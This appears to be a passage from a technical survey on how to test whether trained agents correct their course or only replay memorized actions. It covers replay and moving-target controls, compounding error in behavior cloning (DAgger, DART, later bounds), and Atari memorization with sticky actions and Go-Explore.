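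In a passively stable system, the score is weak evidence of what the agent can do, because the physics removes nearly all the error and the score compares two tiny distances. If the replay ends 0.09 from the target, an agent that ends 0.045 away scores 0.5 and one that ends 0.18 away scores −1, though all three are close enough for most purposes. If the replay ends exactly on the target, the score is undefined. A score near 0 could come from an agent that can't correct its course or from one that had nothing left to correct. To distinguish them, the experimenter would need a push too large for the system to correct passively.

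### Replaying the actions under the same disturbance

The replay in this score is a control, and it is useful even without the score. If the disturbed replay also reaches the target, the agent's arrival is no evidence of correction. If the replay fails, the experimenter still has to check that it succeeds without the push, because otherwise the failure can't be attributed to the disturbance. In *DexArena*, 22% of undisturbed replays failed.

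*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a similar control, although it presents replay as a possible way to help robots recover. After a disturbance, the robot carried out actions from an undisturbed run. For the policy π0.5, average success across the disturbances fell from 73.8% to 49.7%, so the policy's own choices added only about 24 percentage points. Part of the reason the difference was so small must be that the disturbances included changes to the camera, which cannot affect a robot that is no longer using its observations. The replay control is most informative when the disturbance moves something.

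### Moving the target

A replay control doesn't show what the agent was correcting toward. To find out, the experimenter can move the target partway through a run, for example from 10 to 7 on the line after step 5. An agent that observes the target stops at 7, but an agent with 10 built into its rule continues to 10, and so does the replay. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports robots that similarly reached for an object's usual place in training, even though the object had moved.

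In *The Nature of Robots*, the control theorist Powers (1979) set out a general procedure for finding what a system controls. The experimenter picks a variable, pushes on it by different amounts and in different directions, and compares the effect with the effect predicted if nothing resisted. If the actual effect is much smaller, the experimenter looks for what is resisting the push and for the sensor that guides that resistance. The decisive step is to block the sensor. If the resistance continues, the experimenter has identified the wrong sensor.

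Powers gives the example of a statue that doesn't tip over when someone pushes it. An iron rod may be holding it up, in which case the prediction that it would tip was wrong and there is no control system. Alternatively, motors may be tilting the base to compensate. When the experimenter covers a nearby light sensor, the floodlights turn on, but the statue still resists. It tilts once the experimenter disconnects the strain gauges in the base. The system was sensing where the weight pressed on the base, not the angle of the statue, although the two normally change together.

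In an earlier experiment, Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, showed people four cursors that drifted up and down a screen, each with its own random disturbance. One handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. Each person chose a cursor and held it still. For each cursor, Powers compared the actual variation with how much there would have been if the handle had not been countering the disturbance. He scored this on a scale where 0 means no control and negative numbers mean stabilization. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored close to 0 over ten-minute runs. When the chosen cursor was covered with cardboard, the person could no longer control it, but covering the others made no difference.

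*LIBERO-Pro2.0* blocked the sensor in a different way, by repeating the last observation from before the disturbance. After an object moved, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with new observations and never without them. In undisturbed runs, freezing the observations lowered its success by 51.5 percentage points. So the policy relied heavily on new observations in ordinary runs, but rarely recovered when the object moved, even with them. The 51.5 points may overstate that reliance, because the policy would rarely have seen an unchanging picture in training while the arm was moving.

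If an agent receives its goal as an input, an experimenter can also change that goal without moving anything. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D world with a vast number of games. Each agent received images and a description of its goal, such as being near a purple sphere. During training, the goal never changed within an episode.

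The researchers took 500 tasks with simple goals and made the episodes one and a half times the normal length. They switched the goal after the first third and ignored the score up to that point, which left a full normal episode for the new goal. For comparison, they ran the same tasks but reset the agent's internal state at the switch, as if a new episode were starting. The agent scored almost the same with and without the reset.

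The agents were therefore not locked into a routine or a plan they had chosen at the start, and their memory of the first goal did little harm. The experiment shows that their behavior followed the goal input, but it did not test whether they corrected errors along the way, which would require disturbing the state. An agent that made a new fixed plan whenever its goal input changed could in principle pass this test and still fail to recover from a push.

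### Disturbing what does not matter

An agent pursuing a target has no reason to correct every deviation. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan explained why people can repeatedly reach the same goal with movements that differ in detail. They argued that the best controller corrects a deviation only when it interferes with the task. Correcting other deviations takes effort and can add error, because stronger muscle commands are also noisier.

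They define v(x) as the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state x. A deviation Δx is redundant if v(x + Δx) = v(x), meaning that it makes the rest of the task no more costly. For a broad class of systems, the best action is

u = −Z⁻¹Bᵀ∇v(x)

where ∇v is the slope of the cost, B describes how actions move the system, and Z reflects effort and noise. Where the cost is flat, the slope is zero and the controller does nothing.

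In one simulation by Todorov and Jordan, two points start 20 cm apart and must stop at the same place, wherever that is. In another, they start together and must stop with their midpoint at zero. Pushing both points 3 cm to the right moves the midpoint by 3 cm but doesn't change the gap between them, so a good controller should correct that push only in the second task. Pushing the points 3 cm in opposite directions changes the gap by 6 cm but doesn't move the midpoint, so the controller should correct that push only in the first task. Todorov and Jordan did not apply such pushes in these simulations, but the random variation fit this pattern. In the first task, the points always stopped close together, at a place that varied widely from run to run.

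This suggests another control for trained agents. The target could be the whole far wall instead of the point (10, 0), so that a sideways push makes no difference to the task. An agent pursuing the wall should carry straight on from (5, 3), while an agent that follows a fixed path will first walk back to that path. Todorov and Jordan also showed that adding a penalty for leaving a set path generally worsens performance on the original task, so the detour hurts the agent's performance.

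Trained agents are rarely optimal, though, and one that returns to its path may still be trying to reach the wall, because it may have learned how to act only in states close to those it saw in training. Ignoring a sideways push doesn't by itself show that an agent is trying to reach the wall, since an agent replaying fixed actions would ignore it too. The experimenter also has to push the agent away from the wall and check that it makes up the lost distance.

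## Why small errors grow when agents copy demonstrations

A policy trained by behavioral cloning can leave its usual course through its own mistakes, without a push from an experimenter. Suppose an expert crosses a room from (0, 0) to (10, 0) many times, always in a straight line and one unit per step. The demonstrations cover only eleven positions, and a policy that copies them may choose the right action at nearly all of them. But if it once steps sideways to (5, 1), where the expert never went, it has no demonstration of the right action to copy, and its next action may take it further away.

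On a one-dimensional line, a similar mistake does no harm. An agent that steps back from 5 to 4 is at a position the expert passed through, so the demonstrations include the right action there.

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on the same kinds of examples it was trained on. An image classifier can mislabel one photograph without affecting the next, but a policy's action helps determine its next observation. When the copy acts differently from the expert, it therefore reaches a different distribution of states, but training measures error only on the expert's. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, low error on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee success once the policy is in control.

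*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a program learned to steer a kart by copying a human player on a track that floated in space. Adding more of the player's laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The program that learned from it often got stuck against an obstacle, where the expert had never been. Both learners were linear models, so a modern network might cope better with unfamiliar positions, but it would still have no examples of the right action there.

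### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much damage such mistakes can do. Let T, the horizon, be the number of steps in the task, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. For simplicity, suppose ε is the same at every step and the expert incurs no penalty.

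Until its first mistake, the copy is on the expert's course, so ε applies. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is at most ε + ε + … + ε = tε. After a mistake it may be in a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where ε guarantees nothing, so in the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step. Its expected cost at step t is then at most tε, and over the whole episode it is at most

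ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε = 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, as when sorting 100 photographs, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε = 0.1. Doubling the task's length quadruples T²ε to 40 but only doubles Tε to 0.2.

The expected cost can reach the full T²ε, about twice the sum of 5.05 before rounding up, because ε is normally an average over the episode and the mistakes may come early. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* writes the worst-case cost as Tε₁ + (T − 1)ε₂ + … + ε_T, where ε_t is the probability of getting lost at step t. If the copy errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards, its average error rate is still 0.001, but its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

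Quadratic growth can also occur when mistakes are spread evenly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using each prediction as input for the next. With the same T and ε, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 wrong predictions per sequence.

The bound assumes that a cloned policy never recovers once it leaves the demonstrated states. In many tasks it will recover, either because it generalizes from nearby states or because the physics returns it to its course. T²ε is therefore a worst case, and a cloned policy may do far better.

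### DAgger and the cost of recovering

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects training examples in the states that the trained policy visits. In the first round, the expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recorded states and actions. In the second round, that policy performs the task, mistakes included, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state. The algorithm adds these pairs to the first set and trains a new policy on all the data. After many such rounds, it keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

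In the room, if the first policy strayed to (5, 1), that position and the expert's action there would go into the data. The next policy would be trained on an example of how to return. If it strayed to (7, −2), the following round would add an example for that position too.

In the kart game, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off the track, while a policy from one of Ross and Bagnell's earlier methods still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, the stages were about 4,250 units long, and the best DAgger policy covered an average of 3,030. It had learned to free itself from obstacles because earlier versions had become stuck against them while the expert supplied the right actions.

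The guarantee for DAgger depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Suppose the agent takes one wrong action and the expert takes over for the remaining steps. Let u be the largest extra cost that could result, compared with the expert having acted throughout. u is small if the expert can recover quickly, but it can be as large as the number of steps left if the wrong action sends the agent off a cliff.

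The derivation of the bound starts with an episode in which the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. If the policy takes over one more step and chooses the expert's action, the cost doesn't change. If it chooses a different action, the cost rises by at most u. The expected increase is therefore at most uε, where ε is now the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself. Replacing the expert with the policy for the whole episode takes T such changes, so the total increase is at most uTε.

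On the line, where the agent has to reach 10, a step back instead of forward leaves it two units behind. If we count the steps spent away from the target, the expert needs 2 extra steps to recover, so u = 2. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2. If the expert needed ten extra steps, the bound would be 1. If recovery were impossible, u could be 100, and the bound would be 10, the same as for cloning.

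These numbers may make DAgger look better than it is, because ε now measures error in the states the learned policy visits rather than the expert's. Those states can be more varied, and the same network may make more mistakes in them. The full guarantee uses the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve across all rounds, adds a constant, and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. A network too simple to learn the corrections gains little from training on them.

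The constant u also describes the expert rather than the trained agent that a recovery test measures. When u is small, the expert could recover with little added loss, but a cloned policy in the same environment may still fail because its demonstrations never included the expert recovering.

### Adding deviations to the demonstrations

DAgger has practical drawbacks. The expert has to judge what it would do while the policy being trained is in control, and early policies can behave badly. In some later variants, a person takes over only when necessary. Other methods try to include deviations in the demonstrations from the start.

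ALVINN, a neural network from around 1990, steered a converted Chevy van after watching a human driver for less than five minutes. A person who drives well stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of returning to it. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a program that supplied such examples without the driver having to leave the lane. It shifted the camera images so that the van appeared off to one side, and paired each altered image with steering that would bring it back. The network could learn to correct for the shifts that the program produced, but had no examples of larger ones.

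*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead disturbs the expert, adding random noise to the expert's actions during the task so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. It adjusts the amount of noise to match the trained policy's errors, so the demonstrations cover roughly the deviations the policy will cause by itself. With human demonstrators teaching a robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than ordinary cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies DAgger ran to collect its data earned 80% less than the expert.

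Researchers are still developing this idea. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) leaves the expert undisturbed and calculates offline how much noise to add to the recorded states. It then generates trajectories that lead from the altered states back to the expert's path. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) learns how observations and actions vary together in the demonstrations and generates new observation-action pairs without more data from the expert.

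Such methods train a policy on something close to a recovery test. If the policy later recovers from a push, the experimenter needs to know whether the push resembled the noise used in training.

### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

For over a decade, the quadratic bound seemed to show that cloning was a poor method for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the length makes no difference. They studied cloning with the log loss, which is −log p when the policy gives probability p to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 4.6 when p = 0.01, so training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For an expert that always chooses the same action in the same state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

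J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The left side is the difference in expected total reward between the expert π* and the copy π̂. In the rest of the formula, which does not contain T, R is the most reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations.

The proof counts whole episodes in which the copy departs from the expert, rather than individual mistaken steps. Suppose the learner must choose between the expert's policy and a wrong one that departs from it somewhere in 10% of episodes. The chance that the two policies agree throughout all 50 demonstrations is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. Even if the learner chooses the wrong policy, it loses at most R in a tenth of its episodes. The older argument estimated the error per step, then multiplied it by T to allow for a mistake anywhere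 in the episode. Each part can be exact in some task, but together they overestimate the loss.

The result requires the learner's set of policies to include the expert's. The logarithm of the number of policies must also not grow with T. This is reasonable when one network uses the same weights at every step, but not when the learner needs a separate rule for each step. Finally, the total reward R must stay fixed as T grows. If every step can earn a point, R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, though still not to T². For an expert that acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again.

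Foster and colleagues tested this by training copies with the same network design as the expert, so the copies could in principle match it. They scaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not yield more reward. For a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the copies did no worse as episodes got longer. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, they did worse as sequences got longer, because longer sequences needed a more complicated policy.

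Foster and colleagues also proved that no method in which the learner can question the expert, as in DAgger, improves on their bound for every set of policies, even when the expert would lose very little reward from one mistake. Questioning the expert can still help for other reasons. They describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can repair any mistake. A learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can learn just the repair. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that recovering from a mistake can be much easier to learn than avoiding it.

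The error depends on T again if no available policy matches the expert exactly. For example, a human demonstrator may see things that a robot's camera doesn't show, so no policy using the camera can copy every decision. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reviews several recent results in which errors grow with the length of the task even though the copy is as good as the available policies allow.

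Mistakes in the recorded actions are another cause. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to match the expert without these errors. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps. With η = 0.05, that factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200. If the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the states it visits itself, the number grows only as T². In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, language models trained by querying the expert did better than models trained on recordings when the expert was noisy, and about as well when it was not.

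This is consistent with DART's success. In DART, the noise changes what happens to the robot, but the recorded action is the one the expert intended, so the policy learns correct responses to unusual states. In the setting Sriraman and colleagues studied, the recorded actions are themselves wrong.

### Why continuous actions are different

The proof by Foster and colleagues relies on the copy matching the expert's actions exactly. That is possible when the choices are separate, such as left or right. But with continuous actions, the copy departs from the expert in nearly every episode, for example by turning a wheel 3.01° when the expert turns it 3°. Rounding the angles makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can then grow.

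Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that small errors can grow exponentially even in a passively stable system, which undoes disturbances by itself. The core of their proof is a pair of simple systems that look identical in the demonstrations. For one choice of numbers, the state has two parts, p and q, and the agent controls p with an action v. (It has a second action, which does not affect the argument.) The two systems are

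System A: p_{t+1} = 1.5p_t + 0.75q_t + v_t, and q_{t+1} = −0.75p_t

System B: p_{t+1} = −0.875p_t + 0.75q_t + v_t, and q_{t+1} = 0

Every demonstration starts with p = 0. In both systems the expert chooses v = −0.75q, which cancels the effect of q and keeps p at 0. The expert would also correct any nonzero p by adding −1.5p to v in system A and 0.875p in system B, but no demonstration shows this correction because p is always 0.

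Suppose the copy learns v = −0.75q, and a small error in system A then makes p = 0.01. If the agent did nothing, a positive p would make q negative, which would pull p back down. The copy cancels that pull without adding the correction the expert would have made, so p grows by 50% at every step and reaches 1.3 after 12 steps.

The copy could add its own correction, kp. In system A, each step multiplies p by 1.5 + k, so k has to be below −0.5 for the error to shrink. In system B, each step multiplies p by −0.875 + k, so k has to be above −0.125. No value of k works in both, and the demonstrations do not show which system the copy is in.

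From this pair, Simchowitz and colleagues built a family of tasks in which the copy's error during execution can be about 1.05^T times its error on the expert's states (about 130 times for T = 100), until the error reaches a ceiling. This holds for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy whose action depends on the current state, with at most some random variation that is the same in every state. In unstable systems with enough dimensions, the factor can be 2^T, whatever policy is used.

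In simulations of a difficult but stable system, the learned policies made larger errors during execution as training continued, even as their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every policy trained on demonstrations, because the system itself kept the errors from random actions from building up.

These are worst cases. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert reliably corrects disturbances and its demonstrations are spread widely enough around its usual course. Knowing how the system responds to actions would also help, because the learner could then rule out policies that make the system unstable.

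*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that adding noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations is enough to prevent exponential growth in errors, provided the expert can recover from the noise. The noise disturbs the system through the actions, as the copy's own errors will, so the expert demonstrates the corrections the copy will need even if the noise does not push the system in every direction. In systems A and B, any noise that moved p away from 0 would reveal which correction the expert uses. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed amount of noise and did not need to question the expert repeatedly. They also proved that in stable systems, carrying out actions in blocks can prevent exponential growth.

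How far a robot drifts also depends on how it carries out its actions. Many cloned policies output a desired position, and a separate controller moves the joints toward it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) showed that the controller's settings affect how far errors in the policy's output become errors in position. The guarantee was best for soft, heavily damped controllers and worst for stiff, lightly damped ones. Two robots with different controller settings could therefore drift by different amounts even if their policies had the same error on the demonstrations.

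The results fit together once their assumptions are set side by side.

| Setting | Effect of the number of steps, T | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with error rate ε on the expert's states | Extra cost of up to T²ε | Ross and Bagnell |
| Any policy with error rate ε on its own states, where the expert can recover at cost u | Extra cost of up to uTε | Ross and colleagues |
| Log loss, deterministic expert, one of the available policies matches it exactly, shared weights, fixed total reward | None | Foster and colleagues |
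| Recordings of an expert with random errors | Demonstrations needed can grow exponentially | Sriraman and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, stable system, smooth and simple policy | Error can grow as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, any policy | Error can grow as 2^T, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, smooth policy, widely spread demonstrations, expert that corrects disturbances | Error grows at most in proportion to T | Simchowitz and colleagues |

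### Pushing a cloned policy

A cloned policy can use feedback at every step and still fail after a push. In system A, the copy keeps adjusting its action to q, and these adjustments make the error grow. A replay of the expert's actions would do better, because the system itself undoes the push. Twelve steps after a push of 0.01, p would be about 0.004 for the replay and 1.3 for the copy. An experimenter who saw only that the copy did worse than the replay might conclude that the copy ignored its observations, when it was responding to them badly.

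The experimenter can distinguish an agent replaying fixed actions from one that responds badly by checking whether the push changed its later actions. A cloned policy's actions usually change, even if the changes don't help. A policy may also be designed to stop in unfamiliar situations, as in *Learning When to Stop* (2026). Such a policy would fail a test that required reaching the target, although stopping might be its safest option.

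If the policy recovers, the experimenter next needs to know how far from the usual path its training data reached. Suppose the demonstrations of crossing the room include returns from up to two units to either side. A policy that recovers from a push of one unit may have learned the correction from those examples. If it also recovers from a push of five units, it has generalized beyond them, perhaps by learning to head for the target from anywhere. If it recovers at two units but fails at three, it has probably learned only the corrections in its data. Such a limit is likely with DART, because it matches the noise to the policy's own errors, and an experimenter's push may be much larger than those.

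The experimenter can also let the expert take over from the same disturbed state to check whether the target was still reachable. If the expert recovers easily and the policy does not, recovery was possible but the policy had not learned it.

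## Atari agents that replay a memorized action sequence

Agents trained by reward can also learn behavior that works only when events follow one exact course. The best-known cases come from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a research platform that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The agent receives the screen image, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions, and is rewarded with the points it scores.

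The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that some designers got around this by having their games draw a new pseudo-random number on every frame (a sixtieth of a second), even during the title screen, so the game a person played depended on how long they took to start it. An agent has no such delay. In the original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), every game began in the same state and the same actions always had the same outcome, so an agent that once found a high-scoring sequence of actions could repeat it in every game.

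### The Brute

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that only searches for such a sequence. It stores a tree of histories, where a history is the full list of actions and observations since the episode began. The root is the start of the game, and each action leads to a new node.

For each history h and action a, the Brute stores a value q̂(h, a), the most points it knows it can get from there by taking a. Actions it has never tried have the value −∞. After each episode, it works backward from the last action to the first and updates the values along the way:

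q̂(h, a) = r + max_b q̂(h′, b)

Here r is the number of points the action earned, h′ is the history it led to, and b stands for the possible next actions. Nothing follows the last action, so its value is just r. One trial of each action is enough because the result is always the same.

Suppose a game lasts two moves. In the first episode, the Brute goes right twice and earns 3 points on the second move, so both moves get the value 3. In a later episode, it happens to go left, then jumps and earns 10 points, so both of those moves get the value 10. From then on, it goes left and jumps unless a random action leads to a higher score.

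In the experiments, the probability of those random actions was 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of times the Brute had already reached that history. This is around 1% at most and falls with every visit, so the Brute soon repeats the same opening and searches more later in the game. Machado and colleagues justify this narrow search by pointing out that single actions have little effect in most Atari games.

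In a deterministic game, the Brute's past actions determine what it will observe, so following the best path through its tree amounts to replaying a list of actions. It isn't strictly an open-loop policy, because its histories also include observations. This crude method still outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games in a 2015 comparison that Machado and colleagues cite.

Memorization also contributed to a famous Ms. Pac-Man result. Irpan's *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* describes a 2017 system that saved its moves when it completed a level and replayed them when it returned to that level. It scored about 1 million points with replay and 25,000 without it.

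### Sticky actions

To stop memorization from paying off, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every frame, the environment sometimes ignores the agent's chosen action a_t and repeats the action it carried out last. The action A_t that it carries out is

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς

A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

They set the stickiness ς to 0.25. In their experiments each choice lasted five frames, so any delay was usually short. A new action starts on time with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, and two frames late with probability about 0.05. The old action takes up all five frames less than once in a thousand times.

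Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of executing its new one, were meant to disturb play without making the games much harder for an agent that uses feedback. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong action can send it over the edge, so replacing actions with random ones could kill an agent that had played perfectly. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before the character lands, and the old action will probably have stopped by then.

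Even short delays defeat the Brute. The chance that 20 changes of action all start on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A delay can alter the screen slightly, which creates a new history. At a node it has never visited, every action has the value −∞, so the Brute picks one at random. It adds the result to its tree, but in the next episode the delays will probably come at different moments.

The table gives average scores without sticky actions, then with them. DQN is a neural network that learns to estimate how many points each action will lead to. Sarsa(λ) is an older method that makes similar estimates from hand-designed features of the screen.

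| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but the lowest score in all five games with them. Sticky actions made its score fall 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. DQN's score fell 11% in Asterix and rose slightly in Space Invaders, by an amount within the normal variation between training runs.

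Each agent trained for 50 million frames under the same condition in which it was scored, and its score was the average of its last 100 training episodes. These numbers therefore don't measure how a finished agent responds to a disturbance. The Brute scored 308 points in Asterix after training with sticky actions, and the DQN that scored 3,123 had also trained with them. A DQN trained without them might have come to depend on exact timing, and it might have lost far more points when its actions were first delayed. We can use the table to identify which learning methods need a deterministic game, but not to determine whether a particular trained agent was replaying a sequence.

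### Disturbing agents after training

Hausknecht and Stone had already run a test closer to that question. They used two agents produced by HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks by keeping and varying the ones that score well. The agent they called memorizing-NEAT had evolved in fully deterministic games, while randomized-NEAT had evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames. After evolution ended, they tested both agents in 61 games with three types of randomness.

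Random actions sharply lowered memorizing-NEAT's scores, even at a rate of 0.5%. Randomly repeating the previous action lowered them just as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT. The third disturbance, a random wait of up to 499 frames at the start, changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero with or without the wait. But the wait also greatly lowered randomized-NEAT's scores, so a low score after a random start is poor evidence of memorization.

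The drop in score under random actions also does not prove that memorizing-NEAT ignored the screen. A network that reacted to the screen would have lost points too if it had learned good reactions only for the situations it usually met. Replaying a fixed action sequence under the same noise, as a control, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

A recent experiment has the same ambiguity. In *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution*, O'Connor, Nash and colleagues (2025) evolved very small policies, with 350 to 1,050 adjustable numbers, in a deterministic version of the game, then tested them with a stickiness of 0.25. Average scores fell by between 52% and 77%, depending on the settings. In the worst case, the average fell from 1,994 to 465.

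O'Connor and colleagues describe the decline as limited and consider the policies robust. That seems too generous, because the delays that caused the decline usually last only a frame or two. Still, these policies cannot contain a stored list of moves, because they compute each action from the current screen alone. More likely, evolution selected parameters that happened to produce a good sequence of actions from one exact series of screens, and only some of the resulting reactions were useful on other screens.

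### Why random starts are not enough

Before sticky actions, researchers usually tried to prevent memorization by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, called no-ops, before it could play. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reports that most software still sets the maximum at 30. Enemies and hazards keep moving during the wait, so a memorized sequence of shots and jumps will be mistimed.

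After the wait, though, the game is as deterministic as before. With 0 to 30 no-ops there are only 31 possible openings, so an agent can memorize a sequence for each, and the Brute's tree needs only 31 main branches. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well with random starts, and that no-ops make no difference in Freeway. Starting from saved points in a person's game has the same weakness, because there are a limited number of them.

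Disturbances throughout the episode create far more possibilities. If each of 20 changes of action can be on time or late, the same stretch of play has 2²⁰ versions, over a million. No agent could memorize a separate sequence for each, so to score well it has to respond in similar ways to similar situations, including ones it has never encountered.

This is consistent with the result for memorizing-NEAT. Its scores did change after random starts, but it had evolved from a single start and had no chance to memorize the others. Random starts can expose replay only if the agent hasn't trained with them. By contrast, a high score with sticky actions is evidence against replay even if the agent has trained with sticky actions.

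That evidence is weaker when the best action rarely changes. Hausknecht and Stone point out that repeating actions has no effect on a policy that always chooses the same one. The replay agent on the line takes ten forward steps in a row, so any step it repeats is also a forward step. It would reach 10 on time at almost any level of stickiness, and only a push would show that it is replaying a memorized sequence.

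### Go-Explore: from a recording to a policy

A memorized sequence can also be a useful step toward a policy that uses feedback. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) worked on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the agent may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Agents that explore by varying their actions at random rarely reach the next reward.

Go-Explore's first phase takes advantage of the game's determinism. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the actions that led to each, treating screens as the same if they match when shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels. It repeatedly picks a situation, returns to it, and takes 100 actions, usually repeating the previous action and otherwise choosing at random. Any new situations it reaches go into the archive. It could return to a situation by replaying the stored actions, but restoring a saved game state is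 faster. This phase uses no neural network, and it produces a list of actions that would fail if anything changed.

The second phase uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network, with random no-ops and sticky actions. The network starts near the end of the recorded sequence and practices until it scores at least as well as the recording. The algorithm then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats this until the network can play from the beginning. The noise keeps taking the network away from the recorded course, so it has to learn what to do in nearby states. Unlike behavioral cloning, which trains a network to copy actions, this training rewards points, so the network can depart from the recording when something else works better.

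The second phase succeeded in 40% of attempts when it used only one recorded sequence. When it used ten at a time, all five attempts succeeded, and the resulting policies averaged 43,763 points with both kinds of noise, compared with 34,900 for human experts. They completed the first level in 99.8% of test episodes.

Stronger evidence that the policies did more than replay comes from a version that used information about the game, such as the character's position, during exploration. Its recordings ended after the third level, yet the trained policies completed an average of 49.7 levels. The later levels are nearly identical to the third, but hazards such as laser beams switch on and off at different times. With sticky actions as well, repeating the recorded moves could hardly have worked for dozens of levels. However, the policies had trained with the same kinds of noise used in the test,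 so their success is weak evidence of how they would handle a larger disturbance.

In Pitfall, the second phase failed with full-length sequences and worked only after Ecoffet and colleagues cut them to half their length or less. They suspect this is because some situations in the game look almost the same but require different actions. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on eleven games, reports that the trained policy scored 7,588 points in Gravitar, against 13,385 for the recorded sequences. In Centipede, the policy more than doubled the recorded score.

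Irpan criticized the first announcement of Go-Explore because it compared scores from tests with only random no-ops to earlier records set with sticky actions. The 2019 paper fixed this by training and testing with both. Irpan's more serious objection was that Go-Explore's first phase might find a solution that works only because nothing varies. For example, an archer might have a choice between a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. In still air, the archer can memorize the perfect shot at the tiny one. In strong, unpredictable wind, the wide one is the better choice, but an archer whose training was based on the memorized shot would keep aiming at the tiny one.

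Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own example. A sequence that crosses a busy highway by dodging every car is shorter than one that uses a bridge, so the archive would keep the dodging sequence, even though no policy could cross that way reliably. They suggest giving the second phase a wider range of recordings. Another solution is to train a policy that can return to earlier situations despite the noise, so exploration never depends on exact replay. The 2020 paper added a version that does this.

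### Atari evaluation in 2025 and 2026

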